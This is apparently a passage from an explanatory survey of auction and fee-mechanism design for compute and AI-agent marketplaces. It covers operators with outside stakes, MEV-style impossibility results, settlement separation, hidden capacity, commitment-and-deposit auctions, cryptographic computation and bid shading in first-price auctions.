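Markets with few bidders are more exposed to cheating by the operator because the gaps between bids are wider, as they are in the GPU auction. A market for an unusual dataset or a specialised task might resemble that auction more than the simulations. Outsiders would struggle to tell how much the operator could cheat, because that depends on how the services share capacity, and Lovén and colleagues note that usually only the operator knows this.

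## What changes when the operator has a stake in who wins?

A posted price keeps an operator honest when the market burns the proceeds, because the operator earns nothing from the sale, whoever gets the slots. That reasoning fails if the operator makes money elsewhere when particular buyers get slots.

Block producers often have a stake in who wins. A user's trade on a blockchain exchange can push a token's price away from its price on other exchanges. The producer can add its own trade right after the user's and keep the difference. Such income is usually called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

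Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden (2023), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design with Active Block Producers*, add this outside income to Roughgarden's model. Their producer attaches a private value to every block it could publish and picks the block with the highest surplus:

surplus = private value of the block + fees from buyers − amount burned

The producer's private value can vary between blocks in any way, and only the producer knows it. A producer is "active" if this value depends on what it includes in the block, and "passive" if the value is the same for every block. As in Roughgarden's model, software computes the payments and the burn from the bids and the block's contents, so it can't take the private value into account.

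### One slot and an outside income of 7

Suppose a market sells one GPU slot in a second-price auction, and two agents value it at 10 and 5. The operator also owns a database that the second agent's job would use, which would earn the operator 7. An honest operator sells the slot to the first agent and earns 5. If the operator instead ignores the first agent's bid and enters a fake bid of 4.90, the second agent wins and pays 4.90. With the 7 from the database, the operator earns 11.90.

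Suppose the market posts a price of 6 and burns the payment. Only the agent at 10 is willing to pay, so there is no contention, and a disinterested operator would follow the rules. But this operator earns nothing by serving the agent at 10. If the agent at 5 bids 5, the operator can add the missing 1 itself and collect 7 from the database, for a net gain of 6. It would serve that agent even for a bid of zero, since it could pay the full 6 and still gain 1.

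The market could change its rules to let the operator serve whichever agent brings it the most in total. The operator would then have no reason to break the rules, but the agent at 5 wouldn't know what to bid, because only the operator knows how much outside income it would get if that agent won. If that income is 7, the agent's best bid is zero, but if it is 2, the agent would have to bid a little over 4. Banning bids below 6 wouldn't help, because the agent could bid 6 and take a private refund.

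### Why every mechanism has this problem

Bahrani and colleagues prove that a mechanism can be truthful for buyers and incentive-compatible for every active producer only if it never charges buyers anything. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a mechanism meets both requirements, yet for some operator and some bids it charges a buyer, A, a positive price. Let G be the group of buyers that this operator serves, including A.
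2. Replace the operator with one that earns a huge outside income from each member of G and nothing from anyone else. Make the income so large that no fees or burns could outweigh it. This operator would serve A even if A bid zero.
3. Nobody pays more than they bid, so A could get its slot for free by bidding zero. If the mechanism is truthful, A must also get the slot for free when it bids its true value.
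4. But when A bids its true value, the new operator serves the same group G as the old one did, because the extra income made G more attractive relative to every alternative. The software computes payments from the same bids and the same group, so it charges A the same positive price as before. That contradicts the previous step.

The mechanism fails because whether A needs to pay to get in depends on the operator's private value, which the payment rule can't use.

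Chung and Shi's impossibility theorem requires limited capacity and side deals between the operator and a buyer. This one requires neither, but it does assume that the mechanism must work for any operator, however large its outside income. If the outside income is small, so is the damage. Bahrani and colleagues show that under a burned posted price, with the operator free to serve whoever it likes, a buyer can gain no more from underbidding than its job is worth to the operator. If serving the agent at 10 brings the operator an outside income of 0.50 and the price is 6, that agent might still be served if it bids 5.50, but not if it bids less. A buyer that knows the operator has no interest in its job can bid the lower of its value and the posted price, without considering anyone else's job.

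### The cost of letting the operator choose

A mechanism that charges nothing and lets the operator serve its favourites meets both requirements, because bids then make no difference. Bahrani and colleagues ask how much value such a market would create, counting both the buyers' values and the operator's private value. In the one-slot example, the operator serves the agent at 5 for a total of 12, compared with 10 from serving the other agent.

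But suppose the outside income is 0.01 and the first agent values the slot at 1,000. The operator still serves the agent that values it at 5, because it earns nothing from serving the first, and the total is 5.01 instead of 1,000. Bahrani and colleagues prove that no mechanism that meets both requirements can guarantee any fixed fraction of the highest possible total.

Burning can't fix this. The rules could require a large burn for serving the agent at 5 whenever the other agent bids high, which would push the operator to serve the other agent instead. But that agent would then get the slot for free by bidding high, so it would bid high even if it barely wanted the slot.

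The loss is limited if the operator's interests are large compared with the buyers'. If the operator's favourite choice is worth at least β times the most that buyers could gain together, the free mechanism delivers at least β/(β + 1) of the highest possible total, or half when β = 1. A trivial stake can therefore do more harm than a large one when the operator has nothing else to gain.

These totals treat the operator's outside income as a benefit to society. If the 7 comes from customers who would otherwise have used a rival's database, most of it is a transfer from one firm to another. Serving the agent at 5 would then waste value, even though the formula counts it as an improvement.

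### Auctioning off the outside income

Bahrani and colleagues see three ways forward: give up truthful bidding, restrict what the operator can do, or find a way to reveal its private value. Encryption could restrict the operator from picking favourites by hiding what each job involves until it has chosen which ones to serve, though it might still guess what a job involves from other information.

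*Transaction Fee Mechanism Design in a Post-MEV World* (2024), by the same researchers, explores how to reveal the private value. Ethereum has already split up the work of making a block, a change that *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* calls a paradigm shift. Specialised firms called searchers look for ways to profit from users' transactions and compete for the right to do so. A searcher submits a bid with a bundle containing a user's transaction and the searcher's own follow-up trades. The operator leaves the search for profit to these firms and collects their bids. The bids also give the mechanism a rough estimate of how much each transaction is worth to someone other than the user.

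In the simpler of the paper's two designs, searchers compete for each transaction in a first-price auction. If the winning bid covers the posted price, the searcher pays and the user's transaction is included for free. Otherwise the user can pay the posted price or stay out. This design is truthful for users and incentive-compatible for the operator, but searchers have to guess what their rivals will bid.

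The other design, the searcher-augmented knapsack auction (SAKA), is truthful for searchers as well:

1. It ranks transactions and bundles by their bid per unit of size.
2. It finds the lowest price per unit at which everything that bids at least that much fits in the block.
3. A user whose transaction gets in without a searcher pays this price.
4. If a searcher's bundle gets in, the user pays nothing. The searcher pays the price for the whole bundle, or the second-highest searcher bid for the same transaction if that is higher.
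5. The mechanism burns all the payments.

A VCG auction that burned all its payments would also be truthful for users and searchers, and it would create more value than SAKA. But a user could cheat by posing as its own searcher. VCG lowers each one's payment when the other bids high, so a user who made enormous bids in both roles would get in for free. SAKA prevents this because no one can lower their own payment by bidding under extra names.

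SAKA guarantees at least (1 − γ)/2 of the highest possible total value, where γ is the largest share of a block that one transaction or bundle can take up. On many blockchains γ is 2% or less, so the guarantee is at least 49%. In a market with only two GPU slots, each job takes half the capacity and the guarantee falls to 25%.

SAKA can lose value because it ranks an agent and an outside firm by the higher of their two bids, not by the sum. In the one-slot market, suppose an outside firm, instead of the operator, would earn 7 from the second agent's job. Together that agent and the firm value the slot at 12, but SAKA ranks them at 7, so the agent at 10 wins and the total value is 10 instead of 12. In the worst case, an agent and a firm that each value the slot at 10 lose to a single bid just above 10, and almost half the value is lost. Bahrani and colleagues prove that no deterministic mechanism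 can guarantee more than half of the possible value if it is truthful for both groups and nobody can gain by bidding under extra names.

SAKA leaves the operator with no revenue, so someone has to pay it another way. The operator must also have given up its outside income. If it still earns 7 from one agent's job, it is an active producer again and the impossibility theorem applies.

A narrower design lets the operator keep its stake. Shi, Zhang and colleagues describe Otter, a two-asset exchange that processes trades in batches. Its users and the builder that assembles the block do best by behaving truthfully, even if the builder is trading for itself. This requires enough room for every trade and a blockchain that resists censorship, so the builder has much less control over whose trades are included than the impossibility theorem assumes. Garimidi, Heimbach and Roughgarden (2025), in *Transaction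 Fee Mechanism Design for Leaderless Blockchain Protocols*, began to study mechanisms for blockchains where several producers contribute to each block.

### What carries over to AI platforms

An AI platform might have a stake in which buyer wins. It could prefer an agent whose jobs use its other paid services, or one whose data it can reuse. The theorem fits this case well, because the platform chooses whom to serve and the market's rules can't take the platform's outside income into account. The platform usually computes the bills too, which only gives it more ways to cheat. Sealed bids wouldn't stop it from passing over the agent that bid 10, since it could tell that agent that a rival had bid 11.

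The more familiar worry is that a platform selling its own models, compute or agents alongside those of rivals will steer orders to itself. Bahrani and colleagues don't analyse this case, where sellers compete to serve a buyer, but a version of their theorem that allows negative bids suggests what might happen. Suppose sellers name their price for a task, up to a maximum of 10, and the platform has a large hidden interest in one seller winning. That seller could ask for 10 and still get the job. By the same reasoning as before, a truthful mechanism would have to pay every winning seller 10, whatever it asked for. This is a conjecture based on the proof, not a published result.

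The size of these stakes is also unclear. Researchers can estimate MEV from public blockchain records, but a platform's gain from steering a job to its own model would appear only in its internal accounts. Google's advertising business shows that an operator with interests on both sides of a market may favour itself, but not how much an AI platform would gain by doing so.

In a possible counterpart to the searcher model, a platform could auction the right to supply the database for each job instead of supplying it itself. This would replace its private interest with open bidding, provided enough outside firms wanted to compete.

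### Taking the operator out of the payments

Another remedy is to remove the operator's stake, as in the market where buyers pay the resource owners directly and the operator earns a fixed fee for each unit delivered. Lovén and colleagues call this settlement separation. Their guarantee requires that the operator have no stake in the resources and no ties to buyers. It also requires demand to exceed capacity, so that an honest auction fills every slot and the operator can't earn more fees by serving more buyers. Finally, the operator must earn nothing on units that nobody uses, or it could invent buyers for idle slots. In their simulations, no form of cheating became profitable when this last condition was dropped, because capacity was already full.

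In the one-slot market, an operator with a fixed fee of 0.50 earns the same whichever agent it serves, so it has no financial reason to cheat or to be honest. Even a tiny outside interest could change its choice, and the 7 from the database certainly would. Yet the operator could own that database and still satisfy the side conditions as written, as long as it owned none of the GPUs and had no tie to a buyer. The proof works only because it assumes that fees are the operator's whole income. A real marketplace would therefore need a broader rule that also covered other products a buyer's job might use.

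Any ownership stake in the resources breaks the guarantee, for the same reason that a percentage commission does. If the operator receives a fraction λ of buyers' payments, a trick that raises those payments by ε earns the operator λε. Lovén and colleagues call this a "knife-edge" result because the guarantee holds only when the stake is zero.

In the simulations, the operator's gain from a losing fake bid depended on its stake. No buyer valued a service at more than 1. The most the operator gained in any round was 1.12 when all payments went through its books, and 0.112 with separate settlement and a 10% stake. A firm that owns everything it sells has the full incentive to raise prices.

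### Hiding capacity

Settlement separation sends buyers' money to suppliers, which gives them their own motive to hide capacity. In the earlier GPU market, the four agents value a slot at 10, 8, 3 and 2. If a single firm supplies both slots at a running cost of 1 each, it can raise its profit from 4 to 7 by reporting only one.

Lovén and colleagues prove a general version of this for an integrator, the firm that bundles capacity for sale. If the integrator has at least two units and at least as many interested buyers as units, and it receives any share of the payments for its service, there is some chance that the bids will make it more profitable to report one unit fewer than it has. Underreporting in this way lowers the total value created.

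Separating the operator from the payments doesn't help, since the integrator may now receive all of them. Publishing a verified record of the auction doesn't help either, because the record would show an honestly run auction of the false capacity. A firm that is both integrator and operator has the same motive if it has a stake in the payments and its fee per delivered unit is low.

A fixed payment per delivered unit removes the motive, as long as it covers the cost. But the buyers may not pay enough to fund it. If the firm in the example were owed 4 for each slot, it would be owed 8 in total, but the two winners would pay only 6.

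If the cost per unit is known, the market can use what Lovén and colleagues call an envelope rule. The rules set a public upper limit on how much capacity the integrator could have. The market then works out, from the actual bids, the profit at every capacity from the reported figure up to that limit. It pays the integrator its costs plus the smallest of those profits:

payment = θ·*y*(*r*) + the smallest value of [*P*(*c*) − θ·*y*(*c*)] for *c* from *r* to *m*

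Here θ is the cost per unit, *r* the reported capacity and *m* the public limit. *P*(*c*) is what buyers would pay with capacity *c*, and *y*(*c*) is the number of units they would use. With a public limit of two slots, the example gives:

| Slots reported | Buyers pay | Running cost | Profit if the firm gets all payments | Profit under the envelope rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
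| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

A lower report adds capacities to the comparison, so it can't increase the smallest profit. The integrator also can't gain by exaggerating, because it forfeits its payment if it fails to deliver. No other rule pays the integrator more while making honest reporting the best choice and always staying within what buyers pay.

But the rule can eliminate the firm's profit if the public limit is too high. With a limit of four slots in the example, the rule would have to account for the case where all four agents get one, in which each pays only the running cost of 1 and the firm makes no profit. The firm would then only recover its costs even if it honestly reported both slots, so it would have little reason to invest in more machines.

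The rule also depends on someone outside the firm knowing what a unit costs to run. If only the seller knows this cost, no mechanism can always produce the best allocation, give both sides a reason to report truthfully and keep participation voluntary without an outside subsidy.

### Is integration worth the risk?

Under separation, the operator doesn't handle payments, so it loses the interest it could earn while holding the money and has to work with an outside clearing firm. Lovén and colleagues also expect it to lose data that could have helped subsidise the service. They still recommend separation as the default and compare it to financial exchanges, which match trades for a fee without owning what is traded.

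Integration can also lower prices. Suppose buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and a job costs 2 to run. An integrated firm would charge 6, and 40% of buyers would buy. If the operator and the only seller are separate firms, each adds its own margin. The operator's most profitable fee is 4, the seller then charges 8, and only 20% buy. Buyers are worse off, and the two firms together earn less than the integrated firm would. Settlement separation requires a fixed fee per unit but doesn't limit its size.

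This advantage depends on the seller having market power. If several sellers compete until their prices just cover their costs and the operator's fee, the operator still charges 4, but buyers pay 6, the same as under integration. Integration would therefore do little to lower prices in a market with many interchangeable GPU suppliers, but it could lower them much more where a single firm offers the only suitable model.

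Quality control is another argument for integration. A buyer may struggle to tell whether an answer came from the model it paid for, while a firm that runs the machines can check. But if the firm also sells rivals' services, it has to rate their quality, and a bad rating could send the rivals' customers to the firm. The case for integration is therefore strongest when a firm sells only its own services and weakest when rivals depend on its marketplace. Even a firm that sells only its own services can hide capacity or enter fake bids.

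The law generally allows a company to run a marketplace and sell on it, with restrictions on the largest platforms. Under the European Union's Digital Markets Act (2022), a platform designated as a "gatekeeper" may not rank its own services more favourably than similar ones from other firms, or use non-public data from businesses on its platform to compete with them. These rules don't require the platform to give up its ownership stake or send payments through someone else, so a platform could comply and still have a reason to raise prices.

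The Act applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, which normally need at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A new marketplace for AI agents could have far fewer. In the United States, such duties come mostly from individual antitrust cases, like the one in which a court restricted Google's advertising auctions but let it keep its exchange. Buyers in a smaller market who want an operator with no stake in the outcome would probably have to require one in their contracts.

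## Can cryptographic commitments replace trust in the operator?

The fake bid of 7.90 is profitable because the operator reads the real bids before it enters its own. Cryptographic commitments can remove that advantage. To commit to a bid, a buyer combines it with a random number and sends the resulting string of data, which reveals nothing about the bid. The buyer later opens the commitment by publishing the bid and the random number, and anyone can check that they produce the same string. Finding a different bid that also produces that string would take more computing power than anyone has.

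An auction's commitment scheme must also be "non-malleable", which means that the operator cannot use a buyer's commitment to make a commitment to a related bid. Chitra and colleagues point out that some schemes let an operator turn a buyer's commitment to a bid *b* into a commitment to *b* − 1 without knowing *b*. Once the buyer opens its bid, the operator can open its own at exactly 1 less.

*Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) shows that an operator can still cheat when bids are sealed. In its example, one real buyer values an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability, and an honest operator sells it at a reserve price of 1. A dishonest operator adds a commitment to a fake bid of 2 and waits for the buyer to open its bid. If the buyer bid 2, the operator opens the fake bid, and the buyer wins the tie and pays 2.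 If the buyer bid 1, the operator leaves the fake bid sealed and charges 1. The operator's average revenue rises from 1 to 1.50.

The buyer can't object when a bid stays sealed, because a real bidder might also disappear before opening its bid. The auction also can't stop whenever this happens, since anyone could then block it by committing to a bid and disappearing.

### A deposit on every bid

Ferreira and Weinberg's solution, the deferred-revelation auction, makes it expensive to leave a bid sealed:

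1. Each buyer sends a commitment to its bid and puts down a deposit.
2. The operator closes the list and shows every buyer all the commitments on it.
3. The buyers open their commitments.
4. Anyone who leaves a bid sealed forfeits the deposit to the winner.
5. The operator applies the revenue-maximising second-price rule, with its reserve price, to the opened bids.

A deposit of 1 removes the operator's gain from the trick in the example. The operator still collects 2 when the buyer bids 2. When the buyer bids 1, the operator collects 1 but forfeits the deposit for hiding the fake bid. It therefore averages 1, the same as if it were honest.

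In the GPU market, suppose agents' values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the reserve and the deposit are both 5. An honest auction still charges the agents with values of 10 and 8 a price of 5 each. A dishonest operator no longer knows where to place its fake bid. Without deposits, it could commit to fake bids at every 0.10 from 5.10 to 9.90, wait to see the real bids, and open only the one at 7.90, raising each agent's price to 7.90. With deposits, it can open the fake bids up to 7.90 without losing their deposits, but it has to leave the 20 from 8.00 to 9.90 sealed, so it would forfeit 100 to gain 5.80.

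A single fake bid of 9 also loses the operator money. If the operator opens the bid, it takes up a slot and revenue falls from 10 to 8, as before. If the operator leaves the bid sealed, the operator collects 10 but forfeits 5.

An operator can still profit from a lucky fake bid. If it happens to commit to 7.90, it can open that bid and collect 15.80. The guarantee covers only average revenue. An operator that always opens its fake bids can't raise its average revenue, because it is in effect running a different truthful auction, chosen before it saw any bids, and the announced auction already earns as much on average as any truthful auction can.

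### How large the deposit must be

A deposit of 5 is enough here because the values have a "monotone hazard rate", meaning that as the price rises, the remaining buyers never become less likely to drop out at the next small increase. Uniform and bell-curve distributions qualify. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that, for a single item and values of this kind, a deposit equal to the monopoly price makes the auction credible, however many buyers there are.

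*Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (Ganesh and Zhang, 2025) gives a shorter proof that considers one buyer at a time. If the buyer would win even when the operator opens all its fake bids, hiding one can only lower the price and forfeit a deposit. If the buyer would lose when all the fake bids are opened, the operator must hide at least one to serve that buyer, so the operator nets at most the buyer's value minus the deposit.

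With a monotone hazard rate, the most an operator can net by hiding a fake bid to serve a buyer never exceeds the buyer's virtual value, which is the revenue an honest operator can expect from serving that buyer. For example, an agent that values a slot at 8 has a virtual value of 2 × 8 − 10 = 6, but an operator that hides a fake bid to serve it nets at most 8 − 5 = 3.

Ganesh and Zhang also show that no smaller deposit works for every distribution of this kind. Suppose the deposit is only 0.50 and there is one buyer, whose value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, which makes the monopoly price 1 as well. A fake bid of 2 earns the operator an extra 1 when the buyer's value is above 2, which happens 13.5% of the time. It costs the operator 0.50 when the value is between 1 and 2, which happens 23.3% of the time. The fake bid is therefore profitable on average, since the expected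 gain is 0.135 and the expected loss is 0.116.

Deposits must be much larger when buyers may have very high values. If the chance of a value above *x* shrinks like 1/*x*², Chitra and colleagues' formula sets each buyer's deposit at 8*n* times the monopoly price, where *n* is the number of buyers. With 100 buyers and a monopoly price of 5, each buyer would have to deposit 4,000 to bid for one GPU-hour. A compute market could have values like this if a few urgent jobs were worth far more than the rest.

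If the chance shrinks only in proportion to 1/*x*, no deposit works. The operator can commit to a series of fake bids so high that it rarely has to forfeit anything, and earn more on average than an honest operator.

Ganesh and Zhang extend an ascending version that works for any distribution. The price rises in large jumps, for example by doubling. Buyers that drop out open their bids, which determine where between two jumps the price should have stopped. Those that stay in add to their deposits, which makes hiding a fake bid more expensive each round. But this version has no fixed limit on the number of rounds.

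### What the second round achieves

The deferred-revelation auction takes only two rounds and is truthful, credible and revenue-maximising, which no auction with a single round of sealed bids can be. Its credibility depends on the operator being unable to break the cryptography, so Ferreira and Weinberg call it "computationally credible". It does not meet Akbarpour and Li's original definition of credibility, because an operator with unlimited computing power could commit to a bid of 2 and later reveal it as 1.

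The auction also gives buyers a slightly weaker incentive to bid truthfully than an ordinary second-price auction, because truthful bidding is guaranteed to be best only if the other buyers open their bids. Ferreira and Weinberg describe a contrived exception in which a rival makes an enormous bid and plans to leave it sealed only if another buyer sends one particular commitment. A buyer would then do better to send that commitment, regardless of how much it values the item.

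### Messages that the operator can't filter

In Ferreira and Weinberg's auction, buyers send their messages through the operator, and Chitra and colleagues show how the operator can exploit this. Suppose two agents bid 10 and 8 for one slot. The operator tells the agent that bid 8 that the list of commitments is closed and gets it to reveal its bid. The operator then adds a commitment to a fake bid of 9 to the list it shows the agent that bid 10. Neither agent can tell that the other saw a different list or closing time.

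When the auction sells one item and buyers' values have a monotone hazard rate, a deposit equal to the monopoly price deters the operator from adding fake bids and leaving them sealed. With heavier tails and several buyers, the auction may not be credible however large the deposit is. Chitra and colleagues replace the operator's private messages with a public broadcast channel, such as a blockchain, that delivers every message to everyone at once. The operator can still add fake bids and leave them sealed, but it can't base them on bids it has already read. With a larger deposit, this makes the auction credible for values with tails like 1/*x*².

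Private messages are a bigger problem when the market sells several slots. The operator can hide two agents from each other and show both the same two fake bids. If it then leaves one fake bid sealed, it frees a slot for each agent and makes two sales for one forfeited deposit. Ganesh and Zhang show that multiplying the deposit by the number of slots solves this, which would mean a deposit of 10 in the GPU market. On a public ledger, 5 is still enough, even if the operator announces three slots when it has two and makes sure one of its own fake bids wins the extra one.

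### Jobs that need more than one slot

Ganesh and Zhang's result applies when the limits on capacity form a matroid, which means that if two groups of buyers would each fit, the smaller group always has room for someone from the larger one. Two identical slots meet this condition when each job needs one slot. A job that needs both slots breaks it, because that job fits alone and two single-slot jobs fit together, but neither single-slot job can be added to the large one.

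Leaving a fake bid sealed can raise a real buyer's price, but only when the sets of bids that can win together don't form a matroid. Suppose the monopoly price is 1 and the deposit is 5. The operator invents a large job that needs the whole machine and a small job that can run alongside any other, and it commits to a bid of 7 for each. If it opens both bids, a real buyer that bids 8 can share the machine with the small job, and together they outbid the large one. If there is no other serious bidder, the buyer pays the reserve price of 1.

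But if the operator leaves the small job sealed, the agent has to beat the large job alone and pays 7. The operator forfeits 5 and keeps 2 instead of 1. Raising the deposit doesn't help, because the operator can raise its fake bids to match. Ganesh and Zhang prove that the auction can fail under any capacity limits that don't form a matroid, even if the operator can't misstate those limits. This is a serious restriction for a compute market, because many computing jobs need several processors at once.

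### A list of approved buyers

For services that share capacity in more complicated ways, Lovén and colleagues use a public ascending auction. Each agent announces directly to everyone when it drops out, and the operator publishes proof of how much capacity the remaining agents could use. An agent wins a slot once its remaining rivals can no longer fill all the capacity without it. In the GPU market, three agents remain until the price reaches 5, when the agent at 5 drops out. The agents at 10 and 8 then each get a slot for 5, and every agent can recompute the result.

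This auction aims to serve the highest-value buyers rather than maximise revenue, so the operator would profit from inventing bidders. The auction therefore needs a participant list fixed before bidding starts, and participants must sign their messages with registered keys. In simulations, the agents' checks caught every instance of six kinds of tampering, including forged messages from listed agents, and rejected none of 1,200 honest records. But an invented bidder gets through if the agents don't check the list.

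Someone independent of the operator has to decide who goes on the list, and the guarantee doesn't cover a listed agent that the operator secretly controls. Since a firm can run many copies of an agent, a registered key is weak evidence of a separate buyer, and the list would have to record who owns each agent. The deferred-revelation auction needs no such list because its deposits make fake bidders unprofitable, however many the operator invents, so it is better suited to a market that any agent can join.

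### Several firms running the auction together

Multi-party computation lets several computers calculate a result from data that none of them can read. Buyers encrypt their bids or split them into pieces, and the computers together apply the auction's rules and publish the outcome. Shi, Chung and Wu (2022) studied fee mechanisms of this kind in *What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design*. The firms running the computers replace the operator. They can still add fake bids, but they can't read the real bids first or leave any out.

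This lets a mechanism resist manipulation by buyers and the operator, as well as some side deals, even when capacity is limited. In the earlier lottery, where the agents at 10, 8 and 5 compete for two slots at a burned price of 4, a loser could no longer pay to be selected, because nobody can change the draw.

Two buyers can still gain by colluding. Each agent wins two times out of three, so the agents with values of 10 and 5 expect to gain 4.67 combined. If the agent with a value of 5 stays out, the other is certain to win and gains 6, which the two can share. *Maximizing Miner Revenue in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Wu, Shi and Chung, 2023) proves that when capacity is limited, no useful mechanism can fully resist deals between the operator and two or more buyers, even with this technology.

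The operator's revenue must still be zero if the mechanism is to rule out every profitable deal between the operator and one buyer. The computers apply the rules correctly to the bids they receive, but they can't detect whether those bids are truthful. In a second-price auction, the operator could still pay an agent with a value of 5 to bid 5.10. If that bid sets the price, both winners pay 0.10 more. The agent loses money only if a rival's bid falls between 5 and 5.10, and then it loses at most 0.10. A small enough increase is therefore profitable on average. The deferred-revelation auction allows the same kind of deal.

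Wu and colleagues recover some revenue by assuming that at least *h* honest buyers always take part, with independent values from a known distribution. Their simplest design needs only one honest buyer. Suppose there is a slot for everyone, and each honest buyer has a 50% chance of valuing a slot at 5 or more. Everyone who bids at least 5 gets a slot and pays 5. The operator keeps one payment of 5 if the number of sales is odd and nothing if it is even, and the market burns the rest. Because the operator can't predict whether the honest buyer will bid at least 5, odd and even are equally likely whatever fake bids it adds, so it can expect to receive 2.50.

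In a second design, the operator receives *h*/4 payments if the market makes at least that many sales. With *h* = 100 honest buyers and a price of 5, the operator receives 25 payments, or 125 in total. About 50 honest buyers will want a slot, and the chance that fewer than 25 do is less than one in ten million, so the operator has almost nothing to gain from adding bids. A version for limited capacity draws the winners at random.

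A version that removes even this tiny incentive requires a strict limit on how many bids the operator and its accomplices control. With 10,000 honest buyers, the proof holds only if they control at most two bids. No mechanism of this kind that fully resists cheating can earn more than *h* times the average buyer's value.

These results depend on the number of independent buyers, so a hundred copies of one agent bidding for the same firm might count as only one buyer. The computation also needs protection from the firms that run it. The usual methods rely on most of the computers following the protocol, so they offer little protection if one company runs all of them.

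### What verification costs a software buyer

AI agents suit these auctions better than human buyers do because they can open their bids on time, recompute every price and compare records with other agents after each auction. But if the operator hosts an agent, it may read the bid before the agent seals it, in which case the commitment doesn't hide the bid from the operator.

Deposits cost little in interest, because the auction holds them only briefly. An agent risks more by losing its connection between the two rounds, since it forfeits its deposit if it can't open its bid. With a deposit of 5 and a 1% chance of this happening, the agent loses 0.05 per auction on average, and it will stay away if it expects to gain less than that. The operator also has a motive to set the deposit too low. Ganesh and Zhang assume that the ledger has its own upper limit on the monopoly price, so in practice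 someone other than the operator would have to supply that limit.

Moving the auction to a blockchain can bring back an untrusted middleman. Alpos, Heimbach and colleagues (2026) note in *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* that a block producer can leave out rival bids and win with a bid close to zero. On Ethereum, even a one-block delay adds about 12 seconds. In their design, a buyer makes one deposit that covers any number of auctions. The buyer sends each sealed bid anonymously to a committee that certifies when the bid arrived, which requires an honest majority. A second committee, which needs just one honest member, makes sure that every certified bid counts. Only the winning bid goes on the blockchain, so losing bidders pay no transaction fees.

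In a prototype, a buyer took 13 milliseconds to prove which auction its bid was for, and 47 to 159 milliseconds to prove, without revealing its identity, that it had paid a deposit. Checking either proof took about a millisecond or less. These times exclude network delays. They hardly matter for an hour-long GPU slot, but the slowest proof would use up most of the 200 milliseconds available to the phone-based agent. Lovén and colleagues recommend deferred revelation on a blockchain only for trades that can wait and be settled in batches.

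Other designs require more computation. *Cross-Chain Sealed-Bid Auctions Using Confidential Compute Blockchains* (2025) describes Riggs, a system that can force sealed bids open after a delay, so a bidder can't keep one hidden. Each bid uses about 2.5 million units of "gas", Ethereum's measure of computing work, roughly 120 times as much as a simple transfer of money.

Trusted hardware can avoid the second round. It uses a protected area of a processor, such as Intel's SGX, that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The protected area can also prove which program it is running. Trustee, one such system, runs the auction inside the protected area and sends a signed result to a blockchain. If the program opens every bid it receives, the operator can't leave a fake bid sealed, so buyers don't need deposits to prevent this.

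However, the program can't detect fake bids or bids that the operator blocked before they reached it. The system must prevent the operator from running the auction twice on the same bids, because the operator could learn the price from the first run and add a fake bid to the second. Buyers also have to trust the company that made the chip.

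## Is it enough to let every buyer pay its own bid?

Commitments and deposits protect a price that buyers can't check for themselves. The first-price rule removes that problem because each winner pays its own bid. The rule is also simple to run, and a buyer that always bids less than its value can't lose money.

When every buyer pays its own bid, the market loses truthful bidding, because buyers "shade" their bids, or bid less than their values. If some buyers shade more than others, a slot can go to a buyer who doesn't value it most.

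### How buyers shade their bids

Suppose two agents compete for one slot. Their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each agent knows its own value but not its rival's. If the rival bids half its value, its bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.50. A bid of *b* in that range then wins with probability 2*b*, and an agent with value *v* expects to gain

(*v* − *b*) × 2*b*.

The agent's average gain is largest when *b* = *v*/2, so bidding half is the best reply to a rival that also bids half. An agent with a value of 0.80 bids 0.40, wins 80% of the time and gains 0.32 on average. If it bid 0.50, it would always win but gain only 0.30.

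No value is lost in this example, because both agents shade their bids by the same fraction and the one with the higher value still wins. Value can be lost when buyers differ in ways that everyone knows about. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) gives an example from Vickrey in which one agent's value lies between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0 and 2. The stronger agent faces weaker competition, so it shades more. By the paper's formulas, the weaker agent bids about 0.46 when its value is 0.80, while the stronger one bids about 0.43 when its value is 1. The weaker agent wins, and the market loses 0.20 in value.

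An operator can profit by understating the number of slots, because agents shade their bids less when slots seem scarce. Suppose four agents have values spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the operator has two slots but announces one. Each agent then bids three quarters of its value. The two highest values average 8 and 6, so the operator can sell both slots for an average total of 10.50. If it had announced both slots, the agents would have shaded more and the average total would have been 8. Each winner pays its own bid and doesn't know that there was another winner, although an agent that bids every hour might notice that it wins suspiciously often. The first-price rule therefore still requires a trusted party to verify the number of slots.

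### The worst that shading can do

Economists measure the damage from shading by the "price of anarchy", which is the share of the maximum possible total value that an equilibrium achieves in the worst case. At 100%, no value is lost.

An argument from Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos shows that a first-price auction for one item always achieves at least half the best possible value. A buyer that switches to bidding half its value either wins and gains half its value, or loses to a bid of at least that amount. In equilibrium no buyer can gain by switching, so the buyers' combined gain plus the winning bid must average at least half the highest value. The operator receives the winning bid, so that sum is the total value created.

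A more careful version of the argument raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63.2%. It holds even if the buyers' values are correlated, for instance because the same events raise a slot's value to all of them, and no higher guarantee is possible in that case. For independent values, *First Price Auction is 1-1/e^2 Efficient* (Jin and Lu, 2022) proves that the exact figure is 1 − 1/*e*², or about 86.5%. In the worst case, one buyer always has a value of 1 and faces many weaker rivals. Each rival has almost no chance alone, but together they beat the strong buyer often enough to waste 13.5% of the value.

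### Auctioning prompts to AI agents

A possible loss of 37% would deter many market designers, but Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* that markets for AI services should do much better. In their market, a user submits a prompt, AI agents bid for the right to answer it, and the highest bidder pays its bid to the platform. The winner then answers and collects a reward that depends on the answer's quality. An agent's value for a prompt is the reward it expects minus its cost of answering.

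These agents sell answers, but they face the same bidding problem as the agents that buy slots in the GPU market, because each pays for something whose value only it knows.

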